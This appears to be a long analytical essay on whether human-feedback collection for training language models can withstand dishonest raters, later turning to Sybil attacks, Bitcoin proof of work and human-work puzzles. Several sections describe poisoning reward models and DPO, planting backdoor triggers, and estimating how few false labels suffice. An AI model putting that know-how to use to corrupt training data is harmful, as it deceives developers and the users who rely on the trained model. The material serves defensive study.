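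Reviewers may agree on a label because it is correct or because they share a bias. Yang and colleagues call this ambiguity aliasing, and they prove that a collector who treats the approvals as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. The collector needs evidence that would differ between the two explanations, such as a new label from someone less exposed to the bias. Their method tracks both explanations together and uses them to choose the next check. In their simulations, it reduced the expected cost of errors and checking by an average of 4.65% compared with tracking correctness and bias separately. The method needs a list of possible biases and an estimate of how strongly each affects reviewers, so it can't discover a bias that nobody thought of.

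Testing a reward model on fresh labels from the same raters won't reveal an error they share, because the test labels contain it too. Gold questions can expose the error, but only if whoever wrote them doesn't share it. Knight and Leveson had the same problem with the reference program they used to check the other 27. They thought it very unlikely that all 28 programs had a fault in common, but conceded that it was possible, and their million tests could not have revealed one.

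## How much can a few dishonest raters change the trained model?

Suppose a dataset of 100,000 comparisons includes 200 that compare the correct dose of a medicine with a wrong one, and honest raters choose the correct dose 90% of the time. If nothing else in the data bears on the question, a Bradley–Terry fit scores the correct dose higher by $\ln(180/20)$, or about 2.2. One person then adds 300 labels for the wrong dose, which make up only 0.3% of the dataset. The count is now 320 to 180 in favour of the wrong dose, so the fit scores it higher by about 0.6.

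The one-half limit doesn't prevent this, because it applies to each comparison separately and most comparisons have only one rater.

How easily someone can concentrate labels like this depends on who assigns the tasks. If the collector assigns comparisons at random, colluders who make up 2% of the pool will judge only about four of the 200. They can concentrate their labels much more if raters pick their own tasks or write their own prompts, as in PRISM, or if few raters are qualified to judge a subject. A backdoor is the extreme case, because the trigger phrase appears in nobody else's conversations, so no honest labels offset the dishonest ones.

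Labels on other subjects matter too, because a reward model typically describes every reply by the same few thousand numbers, called features, and learns one weight for each. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, study a rater who can choose false labels but can't change the replies, which they consider the most realistic threat. When there are far fewer features than comparisons, many different sets of labels produce the same reward model, so an attacker can often get the same result with fewer false labels. Pooling labels across subjects can also help the collector, because honest labels about other medicines may move the weights back toward what they would have been without the attack.

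### One rater who exaggerates

A rater can distort the model without wanting to damage it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) considers raters who want the model to suit them. Each of $k$ raters is given $n$ comparisons to label. Rater $i$ values a reply at $\theta_i \cdot \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ lists the reply's features and $\theta_i$ contains the weight the rater places on each. Honest labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula with those weights, while a strategic rater answers as if the weights were different. The developer wants to maximise social welfare, the average of the raters' true values. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

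Suppose a developer will give ten raters one of two replies. Reply A is accurate, and reply B promotes a product in a bulleted list. Nine raters give accuracy a weight of 1, the tenth gives it −1, and nobody cares about lists. If the developer estimates each rater's weights and averages them, accuracy gets 0.8 and lists get 0, so A wins. But the tenth rater can pretend to love lists. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, more consistent choices imply a stronger preference, so someone who picks the list 99.99% of the time appears to give lists a weight of 9.2. The average weight for lists becomes 0.92, which is higher than the 0.8 for accuracy, so B wins.

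Kleine Buening and colleagues use the same idea, an overstated preference about something irrelevant, to prove that one strategic rater can bring social welfare close to zero when nearly the maximum was available. Their proof applies to Pessimistic Social Welfare, a 2024 method for raters with differing preferences. They also show that a second such method, MaxMin-RLHF, isn't strategyproof. These worst-case results don't indicate how much damage a typical strategic rater would do.

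Ordinary RLHF, which pools labels without tracking who gave them, would resist this trick. If nine raters choose at random between a list and plain text while one always picks the list, the list wins 55% of the time and gets a weight of only 0.2. But pooling amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which can also reward misreporting.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best possible welfare. Their proof treats the choice of a policy as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. The second kind of rule fails when both options are worthless to everyone.

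The first kind fails, for example, when each of ten raters has a favourite reply, worth 1 to that rater and nothing to the others, and an eleventh reply is worth 0.99 to everybody. Following any one rater gives an average value of 0.1, about a tenth of what the eleventh reply would give. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because estimation error doesn't cause the loss.

Choosing the rater at random removes the incentive to lie, but it doesn't help in this example either. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that this rule is strategyproof when raters' values are linear in the features. A rule that holds a separate vote on each question the model will face is also strategyproof if it counts only which answer each rater prefers, because exaggerating the strength of a preference then has no effect.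 Their analysis assumes that raters have reported their preferences in full, so it doesn't address how to estimate those preferences from a limited number of noisy labels.

### Taking the median rater

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes a rater's labels most probable.) It has four steps:

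1. Estimate each rater's weights separately.
2. Mark out a region around each estimate that probably contains the weights behind that rater's labels.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters, and repeat this for every combination of weights the regions allow.
4. Choose the policy whose value is highest under the least favourable of those medians.

In the example with the lists, the median weight is 1 for accuracy and 0 for lists, however strongly the tenth rater pretends to love lists. Estimation errors can still shift a median, so a rater may gain a little by lying. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the possible gain is at most $\kappa\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\kappa$ is larger when the rater's comparisons say little about some of the policies the model might adopt. If all raters are honest, the loss of welfare is at most about

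$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\,\kappa'\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $\kappa'$ measures the same thing for the best policy alone. The first term shrinks as raters are added, but the second grows. To keep the second term constant when the number of raters doubles, each rater has to label four times as many comparisons.

The guarantee also assumes that values are linear in known features and that the model can adjust each feature independently. The second assumption fails if, for example, the model can only become more cautious by becoming less helpful. The number of labels required is probably a bigger obstacle. In the dataset by Zhang and colleagues, 3,603 raters supplied about 65 comparisons each, while a reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter language model may have 4,096 features. With those numbers, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 8, which makes the bound far too large to be informative.

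The theorem covers one rater deviating alone, not a coalition. A median limits how far a minority can move any one weight, but colluders could still gain by moving several together. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes a different incentive, adjusting how much each rater's feedback counts over time so that honest feedback earns more influence or pay in the long run.

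### How much bad data has changed real models?

*PoisonBench* (2024) trained models on Anthropic's HH dataset, with between 0.01% and 5% of the preference data designed to make them mention a particular name, such as Tesla. How often they mentioned it rose roughly exponentially with the share of bad data. The paper's fitted lines imply that 0.01% of bad data would raise the frequency by less than 5% of its starting value, and that the effect becomes large only at shares of a few percent. They therefore cast doubt on the paper's conclusion that even a minimal amount of bad data can have a substantial effect.

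*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an experiment in which 10% of the pairs were corrupted. A Qwen model favoured the attacker's reply on 1.3% of the corrupted pairs before training and 99.6% afterwards. This preference carried over only partly to the text the model wrote for new prompts. The model's helpfulness score also rose by 18.3 percentage points, so a developer who tested only for helpfulness would have seen an improvement.

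The risk may depend more on the number of bad examples than on their share of the data. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found measurable changes in a model after users gave feedback on only hundreds of examples, even when harmless feedback was mixed in. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers instead of preferences, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that an attack's success depended mainly on the number of bad examples. Adding clean data when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo made little difference.

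*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found limits to this pattern. 500 bad examples mixed with 100,000 clean ones taught a Qwen model to answer somebody named Michael in German, but 400 did not. Adding more clean data to the 500 weakened the effect. When the total size of the dataset was fixed, the effect rose and then fell as the share of bad examples grew.

If the harm to the model depends more on the number of bad labels than on their share, a Byzantine limit on the share of dishonest raters is falsely reassuring. Adding honest raters until the pool is ten times larger makes any vote much safer, but it might do little to protect the model from a few hundred bad labels.

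Most of these results probably overstate what a rater could do, because the attacker in them supplies the training data and so can also choose or write the text. A rater who compares two given replies can only promote behaviour that one of them already shows. Users who write their own prompts, as in *LLM Hypnosis*, have more freedom.

### Why some attacks need much more data

The theory seems to suggest the opposite. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies how many comparisons an attacker must add to an honest dataset to produce a complete target policy. The attacker knows the training setup and can create comparisons with any features. The number of added comparisons needed for the attacks the paper constructs can grow in proportion to the honest data.

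Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, interpret this as the number an attacker needs. But it is an upper bound, which shows how many comparisons are enough and leaves open whether fewer would do. The only lower bound that Nika and colleagues prove is for direct preference optimisation (DPO), the shortcut that skips the reward model. It says that the attacker must add at least about

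$$3.6\,\lambda D^2 - \bar{n}$$

comparisons, where $D$ is the distance between the parameters of the target and those of the starting model (less a small tolerance), $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on that distance, and $\bar{n}$ is the number of honest comparisons. With $\lambda = 1$ and $D = 100$, the minimum is about 26,000 if there are 10,000 honest comparisons. If there are 50,000, the formula gives a negative number and so rules nothing out. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is informative only when the target is far away or the honest dataset is small.

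Yang, Xu and Lai prove a minimum that doesn't have this problem, for an attacker who flips existing labels in a linear version of DPO. Imagine that the model already behaves as the attacker wants, and add up the forces with which the honest labels and the penalty would pull it back. If the total has size $G$, the attacker needs at least $G/(2\tau)$ flips, because each flip changes the total by at most $2\tau$. (Here $\tau$ is the setting that keeps the policy close to its starting point.)

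This helps to reconcile the theory with the experiments. Nika and colleagues' attacker wants to control the whole policy. If the target policy differs from the honest one on every subject, honest labels throughout the dataset pull against it, and $G$ normally grows with the dataset. The experiments mostly tested for one narrow behaviour. If the target differs only on one medicine, or only after a trigger phrase, the forces from all other labels still roughly cancel out, so a few hundred labels could be enough even in a very large dataset.

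### Fitting a model that discounts surprising labels

Since a surprising label pulls harder on an ordinary reward model than an expected one, an obvious defence is to reduce that pull. R3M, the 2024 method by Bukharin and colleagues, gives every label its own adjustment $\delta$. If $d$ is the reward model's current lead for the answer the rater chose, the probability of that choice becomes $\sigma(d+\delta)$. A positive $\delta$ explains a strange label without changing the rewards, but the method charges a price of $\lambda$ per unit of adjustment. (This $\lambda$ is a different setting, between 0 and 1.) At each training step it first sets

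$$\delta = \max\big(\ln(1/\lambda - 1) - d,\; 0\big)$$

and then updates the reward model. The result is that no label can pull with a force greater than $\lambda$.

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) goes further with Hölder-DPO. In its analysis, the influence of a false label is its usual pull multiplied by $\sigma(d)^\gamma$, which approaches zero as the label becomes more surprising. The table shows the pull of a label that contradicts the model, with $\lambda = 0.5$ for R3M and $\gamma = 2$ for Hölder-DPO.

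| Model's lead for the answer the rater rejected | Ordinary fit | R3M | Hölder-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00004 |

Under Hölder-DPO, a dishonest label has the most influence where the model does not yet strongly favor either response, such as on a rare subject. An expert's correction of a mistake the model has already learned from many other raters would have almost no influence. If dishonest raters supply most of the labels on a subject, the honest labels will contradict what the model has learned, so they would have little influence too.

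On real data, R3M classified 1.2% of labels in the HH dialogue dataset and 10.8% in a dataset of summaries as outliers. With Claude 3 as judge, the R3M-trained model's dialogue replies beat the starting model's 64.1% of the time, compared with 59.9% for ordinary DPO. For summaries, the win rates were 62.1% and 57.7%. With 800 test prompts per task, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the gains are modest. In a simulated robot task with systematic errors in a quarter of the labels, R3M reached only 21% of the ideal score, compared with 9% for ordinary fitting.

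R3M's guarantee doesn't cover a constant share of false labels. Hölder-DPO allows up to half of the labels to be false, but it assumes that the model can reproduce honest preferences exactly and would then give false labels very low probability. The second assumption is plausible when a false label favors an answer with a clearly wrong dose, but not when honest raters split 60–40 on the question. If false labels don't affect the fit, the fitted model accounts for only the honest share of the data, and Hölder-DPO uses this to estimate how many labels are false. It then flags that many labels, choosing those the model gives the lowest probability.

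Fujisawa and colleagues' method found randomly flipped labels almost perfectly in a cleaned-up version of HH. On film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, however, it estimated that 24% to 44% were flipped, depending on $\gamma$. It estimated that about 25% of labels in the original HH dataset were false, and removing them improved every training method the researchers tried. Among the removed examples, they often found harmful requests to which both replies gave information. A rater who has to choose between two bad replies isn't dishonest, so the 25% isn't a measure of cheating.

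R3M flagged 1.2% of labels in the same collection, about a twentieth as many. The two teams used different models, and neither had true labels to check against, but a gap this large suggests that such figures depend heavily on the method. A collector could not use either figure as the number of faulty raters in a Byzantine theorem.

Random flips are also a weak test of robustness to dishonest raters. In *PoisonBench*, a variant of DPO designed for noisy labels was more vulnerable to deliberate corruption than DPO itself. Newer methods drop some of the simplifying assumptions about label noise. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) no longer treats all labels as equally reliable, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues) lets the chance of a flip depend on the comparison being labeled.

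### Could the collector borrow Byzantine-robust averaging?

Distributed computing has its own defence for model training. Several machines each compute a gradient, the direction in which their share of the data would move the model, and send it to a central server. Blanchard and colleagues showed in 2017 that if the server averages the gradients, one faulty machine can make the result anything it likes. Three common alternatives are:

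- **Median:** for each number in the gradient, take the middle value across machines.
- **Trimmed mean:** for each number, drop the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest values and average the rest.
- **Krum:** choose the one gradient that is closest to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, measured by the sum of squared distances. This requires at least $2f+3$ machines.

These rules work well if the honest gradients are similar. When every machine has a random sample of the same data, honest gradients differ only by chance. A faulty machine then has to send either a gradient close to the honest ones, which does little harm, or one far from them, which the rule mostly filters out.

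A collector could treat each rater as a machine and compute a gradient from that rater's labels. But honest raters judge different subjects, disagree and supply few labels each, so their gradients may be far apart. Suppose one rater in ten judges replies in Swahili, and one feature matters only for those replies. The other nine raters' gradients are zero for that feature, so the median is zero and the model never learns it. A wide spread among honest gradients also makes it easier for colluders to push the model in one direction without standing out.

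Such rules are also less necessary for raters, because a rater can only choose between two answers, while a faulty machine can send a gradient of any size. When a model is fitted in the ordinary way to all raters' labels together, a rater who gave 65 of 233,319 labels contributes 0.03% of the data. The danger comes from many dishonest raters acting together, or from a few who concentrate on one subject.

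Averaging the gradients of randomly chosen groups of 20 raters, and then taking the median of those averages, would reduce the spread. If 5% of raters are dishonest, though, 64% of the groups will contain at least one of them. The median would also still leave out rare subjects. A subject that only 1% of raters judge would appear in 18% of the groups, compared with 88% for one that 10% judge.

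## How does proof of work stop fake identities?

Majority votes, medians and Byzantine limits all assume that the collector can count raters. A Sybil attack makes that count meaningless. The problem is worst on networks that anyone can use without authorisation, which *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018) calls permissionless. Bitcoin, which is permissionless, solves the problem by letting people create as many identities as they like but giving them no extra influence for doing so.

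### Why a network can't count its members

Douceur described the problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). A computer on a network knows the others only through their messages. If no trusted authority vouches for them, it can directly tell that two identities belong to different parties only by setting a task that one party couldn't do alone. For example, it might require every identity to solve a puzzle within a minute.

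The task has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so a party with $\rho$ times that participant's resources can complete it under $\rho$ identities. If the weakest participant has an old phone and the attacker's server is 1,000 times as fast, the server can pose as 1,000 phones. Even a tenfold advantage matters in a protocol that works only if fewer than a third of identities are faulty. If each faulty participant can pose as ten, the protocol fails once one participant in 21 is faulty, because ten of the 30 identities are then faulty.

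The tests also have to take place at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can use one machine to solve the puzzles for any number of identities, one after another.

Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers doesn't remove these problems. If a newcomer needs five members to vouch for it, five dishonest members can admit any number of fakes. And if 100 honest members run their tests at different times, even the weakest attacker can present a different identity to each group of five and gain 20 identities.

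Douceur concluded that a network without a central authority can keep out fake identities only if all participants have nearly equal resources, they test one another at the same time, and accepting an identity requires more vouchers than there are faulty participants. He considered these conditions unrealistic for a large network.

The argument doesn't apply where there is a trusted authority, and a collector is one. A contractor that checks raters' passports doesn't need puzzles, though identity checks have other weaknesses. Douceur adds that some systems implicitly depend on an authority. A network that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on whoever hands out the addresses. Similarly, a feedback website that allows one account per phone number relies on phone companies.

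### From junk mail to Bitcoin

*Resource Burning for Permissionless Systems* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2020) traces such puzzles to Dwork and Naor, who proposed them in 1992 as a defence against junk email. A puzzle that takes one second hardly affects somebody who sends ten emails a day, but it limits a spammer's computer to 86,400 emails a day. Adam Back's Hashcash, from 1997, applied the idea using a hash function. Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, wrote in the 2008 email announcing the design, *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper*, that new coins come from "Hashcash style proof-of-work".

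A hash function turns any input into a string of bits that looks random, called a hash. Bitcoin's function, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, and changing one character of the input produces a hash that looks unrelated. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input with a desired hash except by trying many. In Nakamoto's *Bitcoin* (2008), a miner combines the hash of the previous block, the new transactions and an arbitrary number called a nonce. The miner tries different nonces until the hash of the whole block begins with enough zeros. Each bit has an even chance of being zero, so $k$ zeros take $2^k$ attempts on average. Twenty zeros take about a million attempts and 40 take about a trillion, but anyone can check a solution by computing one hash.

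The network adjusts the difficulty to keep blocks about ten minutes apart. If miners double their computing power, blocks arrive every five minutes until the difficulty doubles too, which amounts to requiring one more zero.

Each block contains the hash of the one before it, so changing an old transaction breaks every later link. A forger would have to redo the work for that block and all the blocks after it. Sometimes two miners find a block at nearly the same time, and the chain splits. Each node works on the block it received first, then switches if the other branch becomes longer. Under this longest-chain rule, the branch with the most work becomes the accepted record.

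A miner's chance of adding the next block depends only on computing power. A miner with 10% of the power finds about 10% of the blocks, however many identities they use. Nakamoto calls proof of work "essentially one-CPU-one-vote" and contrasts it with giving each internet address a vote, which anyone with many addresses could exploit.

This gets around all three conditions that Douceur thought unrealistic. The race to find a block never stops, so a miner can't use the same second of computing for two identities. Nobody has to vouch for newcomers, because a new identity brings no influence. Unequal resources don't matter either, because the network measures computing power and has no count of participants.

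Weighting raters by computing power would be a serious drawback for labels, because one person with 1,000 servers would outvote 900 honest raters with a similar machine each. Gupta and colleagues instead favour using puzzles to keep an attacker's share of identities below a known limit, and then running ordinary Byzantine protocols. A public website could require these puzzles at sign-up, but it would again face Douceur's problem of unequal resources.

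### Can an attacker rewrite the record?

In a double-spending attack, an attacker pays a merchant, waits for the goods, and then publishes a longer chain, mined in secret, in which the money went back to the attacker. Let $q$ be the attacker's share of computing power and $p = 1-q$ the honest miners' share.

Write $a$ for the probability that an attacker who is one block behind ever catches up. With probability $q$ the attacker finds the next block and draws level. With probability $p$ the attacker falls two blocks behind and has to make up one block twice. Therefore

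$$a = q + p\,a^2,$$

which has the solutions $a = 1$ and $a = q/p$. The second applies if the attacker has less than half of the power. The probability of catching up from $z$ blocks behind is then $(q/p)^z$. From six blocks behind, an attacker with 10% of the power succeeds about once in 531,000 attempts, and one with 30% succeeds 0.6% of the time.

The merchant can't see how many blocks the attacker has already mined in secret. Nakamoto assumes that the honest miners took the average time to find their $z$ blocks. The attacker's progress then follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda = zq/p$, and the probability of success is

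$$P = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{z} \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}\left(1-\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^{z-k}\right).$$

But honest miners sometimes take longer than average, which gives the attacker extra time. *Double spend races* (2017) corrects this and finds that merchants have to wait for more blocks. The corrected probability can take the form

$$P = 1 - (p-q)\sum_{k=0}^{z-1}\binom{2k}{k}(pq)^k.$$

| | Attacker with 10% of the power | Attacker with 30% of the power |
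|---|---|---|
| Success after 5 blocks, Nakamoto | 0.09% | 17.7% |
| Success after 5 blocks, corrected | 0.18% | 19.8% |
| Success after 10 blocks, Nakamoto | 0.0001% | 4.2% |
| Success after 10 blocks, corrected | 0.0008% | 6.5% |
| Blocks needed to get below 0.1%, Nakamoto | 5 | 24 |
| Blocks needed to get below 0.1%, corrected | 6 | 32 |

Both formulas give the attacker a 100% chance when $z = 0$. *A Combinatorial-Probabilistic Analysis of Bitcoin Attacks* (2018) points out that Nakamoto's figure makes sense only under the unstated assumptions that the attacker has already mined a block in secret and wins any race to spread it. According to *Estimation of Miner Hash Rates and Consensus on Blockchains* (2017), Bitcoin's main software shows a payment as confirmed once it is six blocks deep. By Nakamoto's formula, this depth keeps the risk below 0.1% for attackers with less than 12.7% of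 the power.

An attacker with at least half of the computing power is certain to succeed eventually. If the attacker has slightly less than half, Bitcoin payments are safe only after a long wait. Against an attacker with 45%, even Nakamoto's formula requires waiting for 340 blocks, which takes more than two days.

### What the proofs assume about delay

Nakamoto's calculation treats the honest miners as a single team. In *The Bitcoin Backbone Protocol* (2015), Garay, Kiayias and Leonardos call this oversimplified, because an attacker could split the honest miners between competing chains. They formally analyze a model with a fixed number of participants, $n$, of whom the attacker controls $t$. In this model, participants can't identify who sent a message. Time is divided into rounds long enough for messages to reach everybody, and each participant can compute the same number of hashes per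 round.

Their main result, the common prefix property, is about agreement between honest participants. If one of them removes the last $k$ blocks from its chain, the remaining blocks also begin every other honest participant's chain, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows. This holds against any attacker with less than half of the computing power, if messages spread much faster than miners find blocks.

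The proviso matters because honest miners waste effort on an old block until they hear of the new one. Suppose an attacker has 49% of the power, news takes ten seconds to spread, and all honest work during that time is wasted. If blocks are ten minutes apart on average, the honest miners' 51% is effectively about 50.6%, which keeps them ahead. If blocks are one minute apart, it drops to about 47%, and the attacker wins. In the 2024 version of their paper, Garay and colleagues extend the analysis to delays whose upper limit the participants don't know. The tolerable share of dishonest power still falls as delays grow.

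Another result, chain quality, limits the attacker's share of blocks to about $t/(n-t)$. An attacker with 30% of the power might supply 43% of the blocks, and one with a third might supply half. Attackers can exceed their fair share by withholding blocks and timing their release so that honest blocks are discarded.

This produces a one-third limit for a different reason from the one in the generals' problem. Suppose that each participant tries to record its input, 0 or 1, in the blocks it mines, and everyone then takes the majority of the recorded values. Strong validity requires most of the blocks to be honest, so the attacker must have less than a third of the power. (Nakamoto had suggested a different procedure, but Garay and colleagues show that it reliably protects validity only against an attacker with negligible power.)

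The limit on an attacker's share of computing power rises to one half when each input carries its own proof of work and the blockchain is used only to collect the inputs. Each hash attempt counts towards both the input's puzzle and the blockchain's, so an attacker can't gain by moving effort from one to the other. The ledger eventually includes all the honest inputs, which outnumber the attacker's as long as honest participants have most of the computing power. A feedback collector's majority vote has the same limit, except that it counts raters instead of hashes.

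The proofs don't cover a population of miners that changes over time, nor do they show that miners have an incentive to follow the protocol.

### A proof of spending, not of truth

The hash puzzle has five useful properties:

| Property | How the puzzle achieves it | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Costly to produce | Finding a solution takes many attempts | An attacker could produce unlimited blocks |
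| Cheap for anyone to check | Checking takes one hash | Nodes would have to trust a checker |
| Tied to one block | The block's contents are part of the input | An attacker could reuse an old solution |
| Adjustable | The network changes the number of zeros | Faster machines would produce blocks faster than news of them could spread |
| No shortcut for whoever sets it | The puzzle comes from the block itself, and the hash function has no secret key | The setter could add blocks without doing the work |

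Some puzzles have a shortcut. Dwork and Naor's design allowed a secret one, so that an authority could let approved senders skip the work. Similarly, whoever writes a gold question already knows its answer. Such shortcuts are acceptable when raters trust the collector, but they wouldn't work among strangers with nobody in charge.

The five properties don't make a block's contents true, so Bitcoin nodes check the contents separately. They reject any block that contains an invalid transaction, no matter how much work went into it. Even an attacker with 90% of the computing power can't spend other people's coins. Nodes can enforce this because the rules are mechanical: they verify that the owner signed the payment and check the ledger to see whether the coin has already been spent. There is no similar ledger for checking whether a chatbot's medical advice is sound.

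Nakamoto also describes lighter software that checks the proofs of work but not the transactions. It is reliable as long as honest nodes dominate, but an attacker who overpowers the network can fool it with fabricated payments. A collector who accepted labels because they came with proofs of work would be worse off, since nobody else would have checked the labels either.

The computing required would not deter a determined attacker either. If each label required ten seconds of computing on a laptop, the 300 false labels in the earlier dosage example would take 50 minutes. At an hour per label, they would take less than two weeks on a single laptop, but every honest rater would also have to wait an hour for each label. Puzzles are better suited to slowing down someone who wants to submit millions of labels.

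### Does reusable hardware make influence cheap?

In practice, computing power in Bitcoin is concentrated. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Scarcity Is Not Enough*, cite measurements in which the four largest mining pools routinely controlled more than half of it. They argue that the cause may be the resource itself and not Bitcoin's rules. They call a resource parallelizable if it has four properties:

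- It is divisible, so its owner can split it among identities.
- Influence is additive, meaning that it depends only on the total amount.
- The resource is reusable in later periods without new spending.
- It is transferable between identities at little cost.

Let $C(s,T)$ be the least an attacker must spend to have the influence of $s$ participants for $T$ periods. With a parallelizable resource, the attacker buys enough for $s$ participants once and keeps using it. If coordination is cheap enough, $C(s,T)/(sT)$ approaches zero as $s$ and $T$ grow. Maleki and colleagues call this sublinear cost.

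The opposite case is a throughput-bounded resource. Each identity has its own channel with a maximum output per period, and nobody can credit that output to another identity at the same time or save it for later. The attacker then has to supply the resource for every identity in every period, so the total is at least proportional to $sT$. If a participant needs one unit per period, gaining the influence of 1,000 participants for 100 periods takes 1,000 units of a parallelizable resource, plus coordination, but 100,000 units of a throughput-bounded one.

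Doubling one's influence still means buying about twice as much of the resource, so "sublinear" doesn't mean that influence is cheap. A related paper, *Proof of Commitment* (2026), states that extra identities in proof of work cost essentially nothing. This is true, but harmless, because those identities also add no influence. Honest miners can reuse their machines too, so reuse alone doesn't give an attacker a larger share.

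Maleki and colleagues classify the main resources as follows:

| Resource | Reusable | Transferable | Cost of lasting influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining hardware | Yes | Yes | Sublinear |
| Electricity for mining | No | Yes | Grows with time |
| Money held as a stake | Yes | Yes | Sublinear |
| Devices that limit their own output | No | No | Proportional to $sT$ |
| People taking part in real time | No | No | Proportional to $sT$ |

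Mining takes both hardware, which can be reused, and electricity, which doesn't meet their definition of a reusable resource because a miner has to buy more for every block. Suppose a machine costs $3,000 and uses $2,000 of electricity a year. Buying and running it costs $5,000 for one year and $23,000 for ten, or $2,300 a year. The average never falls below $2,000 a year, however long the machine lasts. The sublinear result therefore applies to the hardware but not to proof of work as a whole. Even the hardware is less reusable than in the model, because an old machine's share of the total power shrinks as other miners buy faster ones.

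In proof of stake, influence depends on how much currency a participant holds, and the same money counts again in every period. But a million dollars that could have earned 5% elsewhere costs its owner $50,000 a year in lost income, which the model doesn't count as spending. In a later paper, *Sustained Participation as a Security Resource* (2026), Maleki and colleagues accept that the ability to reuse a resource doesn't by itself determine its economic cost, and list the result for both proof of work and proof of stake as conditional.

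Human attention fits the second class only in part. It can't be stored, since a rater who skips an hour of labelling today still has only 24 hours tomorrow. A person's output is also limited, although a chatbot can raise it a great deal. Attention meets the condition against transfer least well. A rater who can judge 60 comparisons an hour can do 12 on each of five accounts, or sell the whole hour to someone who wants to control those accounts. Companies that supply raters already sell attention in this way. Maleki and colleagues concede that outsourcing, markets for verified identities and automation all weaken the guarantee.

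Earlier in the year, *Human Challenge Oracle*, by Maleki and colleagues, relied on people outperforming machines at short timed puzzles. The later paper drops that assumption because AI models solved 97–100% of the test puzzles. It relies instead on limits to how many puzzles one channel can answer. Its lower bound is on the number of channels needed, not their cost in dollars. If one running copy of a model can answer for three identities per period, 334 copies can keep 1,000 identities active. At a cent per copy, that would cost $3.34 per period.

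## Can a rater prove that a human did the work?

A hash puzzle proves that a computer did work, but someone collecting human feedback needs evidence that a person read two answers and thought about them. The closest thing in cryptography is proof of human work, which Blocki and Zhou (2016) introduced in *Designing Proof of Human-work Puzzles for Cryptocurrency and Beyond*. Their puzzle takes a person moderate effort to solve, and a computer can't solve it without enough human help. Any computer can then check the solution without human help or contact with whoever produced it.

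Blocki and Zhou used the idea to design HumanCoin, a currency whose miners are people. They also designed a password system in which a thief with a stolen password file would need human help to test guesses.

### Hiding the answer from the puzzle's maker

The obvious starting point is a CAPTCHA, the test in which website visitors type distorted letters or pick out traffic lights. To make one, a program chooses random letters and draws a distorted picture of them, so the answer is stored on the computer that ran the program. This doesn't matter to a website, which makes puzzles for other people to solve. But in Bitcoin, each miner's puzzle comes from the miner's own block. If HumanCoin used ordinary CAPTCHAs in this way, miners could read the answers from their computers' memory, and nobody would have to look at the pictures.

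Blocki and Zhou solve this with obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it still works but hides how it works. In simplified form, the scheme has four steps:

1. Somebody builds a secret key into two programs, obfuscates and publishes both, and destroys the key.
2. A miner gives the first program a number computed from the block. The program uses the key to turn this number into letters, and outputs only a distorted picture of them.
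3. A person reads the picture and types the letters.
4. Anyone can give the second program the number and the typed letters. It works out the correct letters again, but outputs only whether they match.

The scheme uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Whoever sets up the system still has to be honest, because they could keep the key and solve every puzzle by computer. The answers also have to be long, because a computer could use the second program to try all 12 million combinations of five letters. Ten letters have 141 trillion combinations.

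The scheme sets its difficulty as Bitcoin does, by accepting a correct answer only if its hash falls below a target. If one answer in 1,000 qualifies and each picture takes ten seconds, a block takes about 2.8 hours of human attention on average. A computer can't tell from the picture whether the answer will qualify, so a person has to solve every puzzle.

Blocki and Zhou called the scheme impractical because the known obfuscation methods were far too slow. A collector wouldn't need obfuscation, though, since it can keep the answers on its own server, as websites do. It would just need puzzles that only people can solve.

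Blocki and Zhou also suggested using proofs of human work for honest preference elicitation, which means getting people to reveal what they really want. Someone who solves 50 puzzles to submit an opinion probably cares about being heard, but a saboteur may care just as much, and the puzzles are no harder for someone who then lies.

### Do machines still fail these puzzles?

The scheme depends on a conjecture that machines would be unable to solve some puzzles of this kind for a long time. In May 2025, that still looked plausible. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested AI agents on 20 types of modern CAPTCHA, leaving out older formats that simple programs could already solve. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles, and every agent did far worse. The most expensive agent cost $94.60 to test and solved 5%.

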